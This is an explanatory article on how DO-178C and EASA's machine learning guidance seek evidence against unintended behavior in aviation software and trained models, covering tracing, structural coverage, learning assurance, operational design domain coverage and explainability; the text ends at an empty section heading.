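# How aviation machine learning guidance treats unintended behavior of trained models

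## What is an unintended function, and how does conventional aviation software guard against it?

An unintended function, also called unintended behavior, is something a system does that its requirements did not call for. Aviation authorities want evidence against such functions before they approve software for flight. Developers have long supplied it by tying each piece of code to a written requirement and then looking for code left over. This method does not suit machine learning models, because their behavior comes from data and engineers cannot point to the part of a trained model that carries out a given requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, and researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have all proposed other kinds of evidence. Judging those proposals requires knowing what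 the older evidence consists of and how much it could show.

### Intended function in the regulations

For large airplanes in the United States, the current rule comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 26 of that year. Every item of installed equipment must be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". Equipment that certification or the operating rules require, or whose improper functioning would reduce safety, must also perform as intended in the conditions the airplane will meet. Other equipment, such as a coffee maker, need not perform as intended, but whether it works normally or abnormally, it must not endanger the airplane or its occupants, or interfere with equipment that safety depends on, such as the navigation displays.

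An unintended function is something a system does that nobody specified. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, lists it as a kind of failure alongside malfunction and loss of function. For example, a stall warning has lost its function if it stays silent in a stall, has malfunctioned if it sounds in level cruise, and has an unintended function if it also retunes a radio. The applicant, the company seeking the authority's approval, has to consider all three kinds of failure in its safety assessment.

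That assessment also decides how much rigor the software needs. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. No single failure may cause it, and it must be so improbable that nobody expects it during the operational life of every airplane of the type. Testers have no practical way to show that a program fails so rarely, so the industry grades the rigor of its development instead. Software whose failure could be catastrophic gets assurance level A. Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor failure conditions, and level E to no safety effect.

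### Where DO-178C speaks of unintended functionality

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, sets out what each level requires. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote it together, and EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces the series back to 1982. The committee finished the current version in November 2011. The document's stated purpose is to guide the production of software that "performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety" that satisfies the airworthiness rules.

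The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one, and an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) gives it the same status in Europe and allows alternatives that ensure an equivalent level of software safety. An applicant whose trained model cannot meet DO-178C's objectives may therefore still propose another method.

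Section 6.1 lists the purposes of verification, one of which covers unintended functionality. The executable object code, which is the program in the form that the aircraft's computer runs, must satisfy the software requirements (glossed as "intended function") and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". The next item requires the code to be robust, meaning that it must respond correctly to abnormal inputs and conditions. These requirements are separate because a program can handle a failed sensor correctly and still contain a function outside its requirements.

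According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its certification engineers, the robustness item was new in DO-178C. That revision also explicitly linked the absence of unintended function to satisfying the requirements.

An applicant shows compliance with DO-178C against numbered objectives, which the standard lists in tables. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) counts 43 objectives for verification. None of them is "show that there is no unintended function". Several together address that requirement, chiefly those on tracing, testing against requirements and coverage. For example, an FAA-sponsored report on object-oriented software describes coverage analysis as helping to show that unintended function is absent.

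One objective comes closer than the rest, but it covers only parameter data files, which are tables of values that developers sometimes load separately from the program. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that verifying such a file includes checking that it contains no unintended element.

### From requirements to code that no test reached

Engineers allocate some of the system requirements to software. Developers refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. Some of the detail they add goes beyond anything in the parent requirement. DO-178C calls these additions derived requirements. The developer must record why each one exists and pass it to the people responsible for the system and its safety assessment. A function that is not in the system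 requirements can therefore be added legitimately, as long as someone declares it and the safety assessors see it.

Tracing means recording the links between these layers in both directions. A reviewer follows the links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and up from the code to find code that serves no requirement, which is where an unintended function would show. The links extend to test cases, test procedures and results. DO-178C made these records a separate data item, but the FAA notes that assessors had always checked both directions in practice.

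Testers must then write tests from the requirements, both for normal inputs and for abnormal ones (robustness tests). Pothon reports that people sometimes misread the version before DO-178C as treating robustness tests as additions to the requirements-based tests. Under DO-178C, if no requirement states the correct response to an abnormal input, the developer must fix the requirements before robustness testing can be complete.

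Coverage analysis looks back at those tests. Reviewers first check that each requirement has adequate tests. The developer then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code ran while those tests were running. DO-178C uses three measures of increasing strictness:

- *Statement coverage*: every statement has run at least once.
- *Decision coverage*: every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, has come out both true and false.
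- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC): in addition, each separate condition inside a decision has shown that it can change the outcome by itself.

| Assurance level | Worst failure condition | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC, decision and statement |
| B | Hazardous | Decision and statement |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None; DO-178C sets no objectives |

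At levels A to C, the tests must also exercise the data and control connections between components. At level A, the developer must separately verify any instructions that compilers or other tools insert without corresponding source code.

Only requirements-based tests count toward structural coverage, as Pothon stresses. If other tests counted, a tester could write one just to execute a leftover line of code. Coverage could then reach 100% with that line still in the aircraft's software, so the measurement would be nearly useless for detecting unintended code.

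When some code remains unreached, the developer has to find out why. The developer adds tests if the existing ones were inadequate, and corrects the requirements if they were incomplete. The code may also be *deactivated*, meaning it is there on purpose and traces to a requirement, but should not run in this configuration. The developer must then show that nothing can switch it on by accident. Any other unreached code is *extraneous code*, which traces to no requirement and results from an error. It includes dead code, which can never run, as well as code that could run. The developer should remove it, although Pothon describes one exception, for code that demonstrably does not exist in the executable and that procedures will keep out of future releases.

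### A warning routine with one branch too many

Take an invented requirement: the routine shall turn the gear warning on when the airplane is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down, and shall leave it off otherwise. The developer delivers this:

```
1  warn = false
2  if height < 500 and not gear_down:
3      warn = true
4  if mode == 7:
5      warn = false
6  return warn
```

The requirement does not include a mode. A tester writes three tests from the requirement, all with the mode at its usual value of 0. The warning should come on at 300 feet with the gear up. It should stay off at 300 feet with the gear down and at 800 feet with the gear up. All three tests pass, so the tester cannot detect the problem from the test results alone.

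The coverage data show that line 5 never ran, so statement coverage is five statements out of six. The decision in line 4 was false every time, so decision coverage is three outcomes out of four. Line 2 satisfies even the strictest coverage measure, since changing only the gear flips the result, and so does changing only the height. At levels A, B and C, the developer must explain line 5. At level D, no structural coverage objective applies and the applicant need not submit source code as evidence, so the branch could reach service without appearing in any evidence DO-178C requires.

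What the developer does next depends on why the branch exists. If maintenance crews need to silence the warning on the ground, a requirement is missing. The developer writes it, gives the reason for it, adds a test and sends the requirement to the safety assessors, who may well ask what happens if the mode changes to 7 during an approach. If the branch belongs to an option for another customer's airplane and traces to a requirement for that option, it is deactivated code, and the developer has to show that mode 7 cannot occur on this airplane. If an engineer added the branch to keep the test bench quiet and forgot about it, it is extraneous code, and the developer removes it and reruns the tests. The developer cannot add a fourth test with the mode at 7 just to bring coverage to 100%.

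### Confidence without proof

Coverage reveals this branch because the branch has its own line, which the tests didn't execute. If the branch were replaced with an unconditional statement at the top of the routine that cleared another system's fire alert, every test would execute that statement. Coverage would then be complete by all three measures, and all three tests would still pass because they check only the gear warning. A reviewer tracing the line back to a requirement might find the problem, as might someone checking which data the routine shares with its neighbors. Tracing and coverage can each reveal some functions that the other misses, but it is easy to imagine a function that both would miss.

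A second gap is that coverage shows whether a line ran, but not which values it was never run with. Testing every input would close this gap, and DO-178C lists exhaustive input testing among its alternative methods. This would work for the small warning routine. With height as a 16-bit number, the gear as one bit and the mode as eight, there are 2^25 combinations, about 33.5 million, which a computer can run through quickly. Most flight software has far too many inputs and internal states for this.

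Vendors sometimes make stronger claims than the standard does. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, writes in its *DO-178C Guidance* that test results, tracing data and coverage data "together show" that all implemented functionality traces back to requirements. Section 6.1 of the standard uses the word "confidence", which is more accurate.

That confidence also depends on things outside the software process. Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C as an assurance case, a structured chain of claims and evidence. They observed that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If a requirement calls for something harmful, code that traces perfectly to it will implement the harmful behavior. They also found it difficult to discern the argument's "warrants", the reasons a piece of evidence should support a conclusion.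 This matters for anyone who wants to replace coverage, because a replacement has to serve the same purpose and DO-178C does not spell out exactly what that purpose is.

### What changes with a trained model

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, most of these are weights, which set how strongly one stage of the calculation influences the next. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) concentrate on supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which they consider a reasonable first step toward certification. In this kind of learning, engineers collect a training dataset of pairs (x, u), each an input with its correct answer. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ of a function h_θ to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far the function's answers are from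 the correct ones. According to Delseny and colleagues, data essentially determine the behavior of such a component, whereas instructions determine the behavior of classical software.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a neural network that finds airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. They used a flight simulator to generate labeled images at four airports and settled on 500. Of these, 55% were *training data*, from which the algorithm set the network's weights. Another 15% were *validation data*, which engineers use during development to compare settings, such as how much the algorithm changes the weights at each step. The remaining 30%, or 150 images, were *test data*, which engineers set aside to estimate how well the finished model will do on images it did not learn from. The team also took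 about 50 real frames from online videos of taxiing airplanes, first to test the trained model under realistic conditions and then to train it further. After training, the team froze the weights, so the network does not keep learning in operation.

These sets stay separate only if engineers avoid using the test data to guide development. Dmitriev and colleagues enlarged their dataset in steps, from 100 images to 500, until precision on the test data reached the level they wanted. When engineers repeatedly use test results to make such decisions, the final score may overstate the model's performance.

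The sign detector does have requirements. It must recognize signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, process an image within 100 milliseconds and reach an average precision above 95%. A reviewer would expect to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions a model performs. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because the program that runs a network is a short, repetitive series of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, and almost every input executes all of it. They cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. The developer can therefore meet the coverage objective without learning anything about the model. If the network has learned to classify red billboards as stop signs, the developer won't discover this by looking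 for unexecuted code, because the error comes from the same weights that recognize real signs.

Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the idea of avoiding this problem by treating the weights as a parameter data file, although DO-178C already has rules for data that shape a program's behavior. The developer would have to verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents, which is feasible for a small configuration table but, in their judgment, impossible for a large network. Testing every possible input is also infeasible. The sign detector takes an image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colors, and at eight bits per color value, the number of possible inputs has more than 118,000 digits. Dmitriev and colleagues limited their case for approval to level D, where the problematic objectives do not apply, while EASA focused on the data and the training process, an approach it calls learning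 assurance.

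## How does EASA restate the objective for trained models?

EASA sets out its approach in a series of concept papers that give companies early notice of what it is likely to expect from them. It issued the latest finished paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), in March 2024. At Level 1, an AI system assists people, who carry out every action themselves. At Level 2, it can also choose and carry out actions, while a person supervises it and can override it. EASA names "robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" among the main challenges for both levels.

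Most of the technical content consists of numbered objectives for the applicant. The letters in each number show which part of the work the objective belongs to, such as DM for data management, LM for learning, IMP for implementation and EXP for explainability. Under many objectives, EASA adds an anticipated means of compliance, a method it expects to accept but has not adopted.

### The definition of learning assurance

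EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The result should be an AI/ML constituent that satisfies its requirements at a specified level of performance, with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". The constituent is the bounded set of hardware and software that contains the trained model and its pre- and post-processing. In Dmitriev and colleagues' airport sign detector, the constituent would include the code that prepares each camera picture for the network.

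DO-178C demands that code satisfy its requirements and that there be confidence in the absence of unintended functionality. EASA keeps the first demand but replaces the second with generalization, which means performing adequately on data the model has not seen, and robustness, which means behaving acceptably in adverse conditions. EASA's definition does not mention unintended behavior.

This exchange makes some sense for common unintended behavior. If the sign detector labels red billboards as stop signs, each billboard in the test data counts as an error, so a model that makes few errors on well-chosen test data is unlikely to have common unintended behavior. The tests can still miss rare behavior. If the detector goes wrong on a single advertisement at a single airport, its average precision will hardly change, and no robustness test will include that advertisement unless a tester thinks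 of it.

The definition also shifts attention from the model to how engineers built it. The errors EASA wants engineers to find include wrong labels, gaps in a source database, and differences between the camera that collected the data and the one on the aircraft. An engineer can correct all of these without knowing what the trained weights compute. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, attributes the shortcomings of the existing standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. EASA still keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and adapts it only for the design layers that depend on learning.

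### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to detailed design and code, then up the right side, testing first the pieces and then the whole. EASA and the company Daedalean adapted this drawing to machine learning in a 2020 joint report, and reproduced their version in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021). The V becomes a W because the applicant first builds and checks the trained model, then does the same for the *inference model*, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

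In EASA's account, the applicant first works out what the system requirements assigned to the AI/ML constituent mean for safety, security, function, operation and interfaces. The applicant also defines the operational design domain (ODD), the declared ranges of conditions and inputs in which the constituent should work. For a camera system, these can include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Separate data quality requirements cover matters such as the accuracy and origin of the data, the labeling process and how independent the test data must be from the training data.

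Later steps can produce derived requirements, which the applicant must pass on to the safety assessors, as under DO-178C. The assessors therefore see declared additions, but this process does not catch behavior a model learns from its data, because nobody writes that behavior down as a requirement.

In the next step, data management, engineers collect data across the ODD, label and clean them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data point with the other two. EASA would ideally like the test set to come from real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. The sign detector's simulated test images would not meet that ideal. Engineers must also be able to trace each dataset to its source and reproduce every operation that produced it.

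EASA does not accept models that continue learning in service. Before training, the applicant describes the model's architecture and sets requirements for the learning itself, including the training algorithm, the loss function and acceptable levels of stability and robustness. The applicant must also provide a generalization bound, which limits how much larger the error could be in operation than in development. Engineers then train the model, measure it on the validation data and repeat until it performs well enough. They may choose a simpler model that fits the data less closely, as long as it meets its performance requirements, partly because simpler models are easier to explain.

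Learning process verification is the middle peak of EASA's W-shaped process. Engineers measure the trained model's performance on the test data, test the model against its requirements, and examine its stability and robustness. If the results are poor, they can correct the data or the settings, but EASA warns that this may invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new set. The sign detector's developers relied on their test results in this way.

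The robustness tests depart from DO-178C's requirements-based testing in one respect. Besides edge cases and inputs from outside the ODD, EASA suggests "adversarial" test cases, which it describes as "not based on the requirements". Because unintended behavior also falls outside the requirements, these cases may reveal it.

At the start of the second half of the W-shaped process, the applicant's engineers freeze the weights, remove anything needed only for training, convert the model to a format the aircraft's computer can use, and develop the software or hardware that runs it. For software, EASA expects AMC 20-115D, and through it DO-178C, to cover most of this last task. The traditional evidence against unintended functions therefore still applies to the code around the weights.

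On the second upward stroke of the W, the applicant checks that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties and repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model. The applicant then runs requirements-based tests on the target hardware, first on the constituent alone and then within its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors. A step that EASA calls verification of verification comes next, before the ordinary verification of requirements at the top of the W.

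### Where the old demand lands

Section C.3.1.9 of the concept paper has the applicant verify that all the data management and learning steps have taken place, with the necessary coverage. EASA says this "supports the confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour" in the model and the constituent. In the note that follows, EASA adds that development explainability reinforces "the absence of unintended function".

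Verification of verification has three objectives. DM-08 requires the applicant to confirm that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate, while LM-16 and IMP-12 require confirmation that verification of the trained model and of the constituent is complete. The applicant reviews test procedures and results, justifies discrepancies, and checks that the tests cover the requirements and the ODD. EASA applies these objectives to every change in an approved model's use or environment. An applicant who only moves the model to new computer hardware must still repeat the verification of verification, even if earlier evidence can be used for most of the learning objectives.

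All of this checks earlier verification work. No objective requires the applicant to show directly that unintended behavior is absent. DO-178C has no such objective either, so EASA has not dropped an existing rule. Structural coverage, though, gives the developer particular lines of code to explain. Verification of verification may reveal that a requirement has no test or that the test data miss part of the ODD, but these findings don't identify any particular behavior of the model.

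EASA comes closer to DO-178C's treatment of deactivated code when an applicant reuses somebody else's model. Under objective RU-03, an applicant who adopts an off-the-shelf model must analyze the functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them. The objective also applies to *transfer learning*, where engineers retrain an existing model for a new task. If a company buys a network that recognizes 80 kinds of object and needs it only for airplanes, its engineers can block the other 79 outputs, and a tester can confirm that the block works. But the block leaves in place most of what the network learned in order to produce those outputs, and many of the weights behind them probably help to recognize airplanes too.

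### DO-178C evidence and its nearest counterparts

The table pairs each kind of DO-178C evidence with the EASA objectives that do the most similar job.

| DO-178C element | EASA objective | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based tests | LM-10 | Tests the trained model against its requirements |
| Robustness tests | LM-12 | Checks stability under small input changes, such as sensor noise |
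| Robustness tests | LM-13 | Checks behavior in adverse conditions |
| Coverage of requirements | LM-16 | Confirms that verification of the trained model is complete |
| Coverage of requirements | IMP-12 | Confirms that verification of the constituent is complete |
| Structural coverage | DM-08 | Confirms that the test data cover the ODD |
| Tracing | EXP-02 | Works out what needs explaining, and to whom |
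| Tracing | EXP-03 | Documents the methods that supply the explanations |
| None | LM-04 | Provides a generalization bound |
| None | LM-14 | Checks that bound on the test data |
| None | LM-11 | Analyzes the stability of the learning algorithm |

Conventional software has little need for the last three objectives. Compiling the same source code twice with the same tools and settings should produce the same program, but training a network twice from different random starting weights produces two different networks. LM-11 concerns how much such differences matter. With conventional code, testers can also often argue from the structure that an untested input will follow the same path as a tested one. They can't make that argument from a network's weights, so EASA uses a statistical generalization bound instead.

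Tracing is the loosest match. An engineer who traces a dataset to its source may learn where a wrong label came from, but not which weights serve which requirement. Of the objectives in the table, only EXP-02 and EXP-03 address how the model produces its outputs, so they matter more than their place in a short note suggests.

### Explanations as evidence

EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Operational explainability serves end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Development explainability serves engineers and certification authorities before approval, and maintenance staff and accident investigators afterwards. EASA wants development explainability partly to establish causal relationships between a model's input and output,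 expose undesirable bias, and find areas of the input space where the model performs poorly, any of which could reveal unintended behavior.

The applicant first identifies everyone other than the end users who needs explanations. Under EXP-02, the applicant characterizes what each group needs to support development and learning assurance. Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents methods that meet those needs, whether they explain the model itself or its individual outputs. If an approved model moves to another airport, EASA expects no change under EXP-02, but EXP-03 applies again. An applicant who uses an off-the-shelf model can take credit from its documentation for EXP-03, but has to find other means if that documentation is insufficient.

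An explanation could reveal unintended behavior even after the sign detector has passed every test. Suppose an engineer uses a method that colors each pixel of a test image by how much it influenced the output. The engineer expects the letters and outline of a stop sign to stand out. Instead, the whole red surface stands out and the letters have little influence, which suggests that the detector responds to large patches of red. The engineer then makes test images with red billboards, and the detector labels the billboards as stop signs. The team can now add billboards to the training data and write a test for them.

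The explanation exposed a fault while every test was passing, as the coverage data did for the gear warning routine. Interpreting the coverage data required no judgment, because line 5 had either run or not. The engineer with the colored image had to decide that the red surface was suspicious, and a colleague might have found it natural for a red sign. The image also explains only one output, and a detector can rely on letters in one picture and on color in the next.

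"Reliable" is the hardest part of EASA's definition to satisfy. The colored image is calculated, and the calculation can misrepresent the network. The engineer can check it by repainting the sign green. If the detector still reports a stop sign with the same confidence, red mattered less than the image indicated. Such checks can expose a bad explanation, but only for the pictures that someone checks. A misleading explanation is more dangerous when it looks right. If the method had highlighted the letters, the engineer would have had no reason to try billboards. Explanations can therefore help engineers find unintended behavior, but even many reassuring ones are weak evidence that there is none.

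EASA says it aims to open the "AI black box" only "as much as practicable", and it does not promise that an applicant who follows the W-shaped process will end up with a transparent network. It concedes that it may not always be possible to open the box as far as the objectives for AI assurance and human factors require, and cautions that current technology may not be able to meet some of these objectives. A separate part of the framework, on safety risk mitigation, addresses the remaining risk.

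Monitoring in service offers some further protection. The constituent's requirements should include monitoring the ODD and performance, detecting inputs from outside the expected distribution, and recording data for later investigation. Such a monitor might detect when the sign detector is operating in a snowstorm that its ODD excludes. But a red billboard on a clear day could be well inside the ODD, in which case the monitor would not raise an alert.

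### The wording from 2021 to 2026

EASA has changed how it describes the problem. In the draft of its first concept paper, which NASA reproduced in slides prepared in May 2021 for the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, EASA wrote of a "lack of guarantee" on the absence of "unintended function". In the final text, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01, December 2021), EASA described the challenge as "elaborating pertinent guarantees" on robustness and on that absence. In Issue 02, EASA wrote of "ensuring" both and replaced "unintended function" with "unintended behaviour".

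"Behaviour" suits a trained model better than "function". A detector that mistakes billboards for stop signs has one function, detecting signs, and performs it badly. The mistake is hard to describe as a second function. EASA may not have intended the change as a redefinition, though, because it still writes "unintended function" in the note on explainability.

EASA and Daedalean called the final check "independent data and learning verification" in 2020. EASA shortened this to "data and learning verification" in Issue 01, then changed it to "verification of verification" in Issue 02. The newest name describes the work most accurately, since the applicant is reviewing evidence that already exists.

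Neither concept paper is a rule. EASA states in both that the document is not "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee final approval. EASA can still use the material in an individual project, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document for handling a particular issue during certification. An applicant may therefore have to deal with these objectives long before they become part of any regulation.

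EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. The NPA is a non-binding draft that proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis for the work. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

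A discussion paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities still describes the NPA as a proposal. It includes questions that authorities might ask applicants. One is how the applicant verifies that a model meets its intended function at an appropriate level of performance, with the necessary generalization and robustness. Another, under operational monitoring, is how an organization detects and manages "unexpected behaviour" after deployment. The phrase "unintended behaviour" does not occur. The paper is a four-page summary and does not determine what the final specifications will require, but like the definition of learning assurance, it ties evidence before approval to the intended function and leaves unexpected behaviour to monitoring in service.

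EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 on June 3, 2026, took comments until August 12, and describes it as the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap. As a consultation draft, it has less standing than Issue 02. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. It also covers more techniques, including symbolic AI, which works with explicit logic and knowledge, and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning makes unintended behavior harder to rule out because a model can get a high reward by behaving in ways its designers did not intend, whereas in supervised learning engineers can compare each output with a labeled correct answer.

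Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. The terms of reference list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. When EASA listed its recent AI work for the September 2026 conference, it included NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but no second NPA.

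## What replaces code coverage as the sign that verification is complete?

A single input image can execute all of a neural network's code, so applicants can't use code coverage to judge whether testing is finished. EASA has them measure coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) instead. The applicant has to show that the datasets cover the declared ranges of conditions and that the model performs well across them. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how the applicant defined the ODD.

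### How an applicant writes the ODD

The applicant starts from the operational domain (OD), which describes the operating conditions of the whole system. Under objective DA-03, the applicant then lists the parameters that matter to the AI/ML constituent and traces each one to the OD where possible. Some parameters have no counterpart there, such as blur from camera vibration, which matters to a network that processes images but would rarely appear in a description of the airplane's operations.

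Most parameters get a range, which can depend on another parameter. An ODD for the airport sign detector might allow taxiing at up to 30 knots on dry pavement but only 15 on wet. Other parameters, such as the type of weather, have no natural scale, so the applicant has to define them in words.

EASA lets the applicant make the ODD narrower than the OD, so that it includes only conditions in which the model meets its requirements. It also suggests that the applicant could stop refining the ODD once the model reaches some of its performance targets. If the sign detector fails in snow, for example, the applicant can exclude snow. This is a reasonable way to limit a product, as long as something prevents crews from relying on it in snow, but it also lets the applicant fit the ODD's boundaries to the model.

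Under objective DA-07, experts on the system and on the constituent review the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies. They have to judge whether the list of parameters is complete, and EASA offers no calculation that would reveal a missing one.

Developers of self-driving cars also use ODDs, but build them from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data instead. It proposes dimensions along which engineers can define the ODD's parameters, and it sorts the data an application may receive into categories. This suits EASA's purpose because applicants use the ODD to select, collect and prepare data, and later to monitor the data that arrive in service.

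### A boundary in place of a trace

A reviewer can trace a trained model's requirement to a set of conditions and to the data engineers collected under them, but not to particular weights. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA calls the OD and ODD together a "proxy" for traceability. According to the essay, the applicant can't show which rule produced an output, but can show that the output occurred within the declared boundaries.

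A reviewer learns much less from the ODD than from a trace. If the sign detector labels a red billboard as a stop sign on a clear day, the ODD shows only that the detector was working in permitted conditions. The applicant therefore can't blame the conditions for the mistake, but the ODD doesn't help the reviewer find its cause.

### Checking the data against the ODD

The applicant verifies the data throughout data management (objective DM-07), and at the end reassesses the ODD and confirms that the test data cover all of it (DM-08). EASA wants the data to be complete, representative, correct, traceable and independent.

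Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A dataset is complete if it includes every part of the ODD, and representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they will in service. Suppose one in 10,000 operational pictures shows snow at sunset. A representative test set of 10,000 pictures has about a 37% chance of containing none. Engineers can make the set more complete by adding 200 pictures of snowy sunsets, but these conditions would then be heavily overrepresented, and the model's average score would no longer estimate its performance in service. The engineers would have to weight the results or report the added pictures separately.

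Engineers can check completeness by dividing each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. An empty box is the closest equivalent to a line of code that no test has run. However, ten parameters with four intervals each produce 4^10 = 1,048,576 boxes. The 150 test images that Dmitriev and colleagues set aside for their sign detector could fill at most 0.014% of them.

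EASA names several other methods, some taken from interim work by Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year research project for the agency.

| Method | What engineers examine | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit tests, such as chi-square or Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Whether a parameter's values follow the expected distribution | Too few pictures with a low sun |
| Principal component analysis | A projection of the data into two or three dimensions | Dense clusters or empty areas |
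| Graph-based analysis | How samples spread over combinations of features, when there are few features | Most samples follow a few patterns |
| Entropy-based analysis | How complex the samples in each region are | A complex region with too few samples |
| Sample-wise similarity analysis | How closely one dataset resembles another | Test data unlike the training data |
| Distribution discriminator | The probability that a dataset comes from the expected distribution | A low probability |

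Each method has limitations. A fit test needs an expected distribution to compare with, and EASA describes reliable information about distributions as one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness. A projection can hide a gap, because points that are far apart in the full data may appear next to each other on the plot. A distribution discriminator works on unlabeled data, so it takes little effort to check. It should give a high probability to data from the expected distribution and a low probability to other data, but engineers can test whether it gives other data a low probability only with examples they have thought of.

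Correct data requires more than accurate labels. EASA also warns of errors caused by relying on a single source, sampling, and cleaning the data. For example, an engineer who removes odd-looking pictures as outliers might remove the only one with a red billboard and lose the chance to discover the detector's mistake.

EASA's independence rule requires that the test set share no data points with the training and validation sets, though EASA might accept some overlap at low criticality. The rule is weak for video because two neighboring frames from the same taxi run count as different data points but show almost the same scene. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test is a poor measure of how the model handles new scenes.

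### What happened when MLEAP tried the methods

*MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) identifies more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. Some concern the design of the ODD, others the development process or other data quality requirements. The team drew on more than 80 references to select methods, then tried them on small practice datasets, larger familiar ones, and finally three aviation use cases: a collision-avoidance system, detecting damage in pictures of aircraft, and transcribing air traffic controllers' speech.

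The methods produced results for the collision-avoidance tables and images. For speech, the team used embeddings, which represent recordings as lists of numbers, and found nothing helpful. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the 15 or more factors. An engineer who finds a gap in a plot may therefore be unable to tell whether the operational design domain (ODD) was wrong, the data collection was unbalanced or a cleaning step removed data.

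Galibert and colleagues also struggled to get direct numbers for either property, largely because most methods and tools were not designed for this purpose. They described all the methods as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis, but they found the results encouraging and dismissed few methods. Such results give an expert reviewer useful evidence, though they are far less definite than a structural coverage report.

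### From a million combinations to 720 pairs

The two objectives that close verification, LM-16 for the trained model and IMP-12 for the constituent, include an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Ten parameters form 45 pairs. On a loose reading, the applicant could produce 45 analyses, each showing how performance varies with two parameters. On the stricter reading that is usual in software testing, the tests must include every pair of *values*. If each parameter has four values, each pair of parameters has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations:

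45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values

Covering every pair of values is far more manageable than covering all 1,048,576 combinations, because each test condition fixes all ten values and so covers 45 pairs at once. This takes at least 16 conditions, and a suitable set of 64 is certainly enough. The applicant would still need many pictures for each condition to measure performance with any precision, and EASA gives no minimum for either objective.

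The total also depends on choices the applicant makes. Brightness has no natural set of four values, so the applicant has to decide how to divide its range. With ten intervals per parameter, there are 4,500 pairs instead of 720. Removing one of the ten parameters reduces the 720 pairs to 576, and the same tests then cover a larger share of the total. Developers can't improve their coverage this way under DO-178C, because the code determines what 100% means and they would have to delete some of it to lower the total. With an ODD, the main protections against a parameter list that is too short are the expert review and the reassessment under DM-08.

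LM-16 also requires the applicant to have checked the trained model's stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD and not just for the pairs. IMP-12 does not repeat this, but another objective, IMP-09, has the applicant check the inference model's stability throughout the ODD. These checks can miss unintended behavior that is itself stable, such as a detector mistaking a reflection for a sign both with and without a little noise.

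### A fault that needs three conditions

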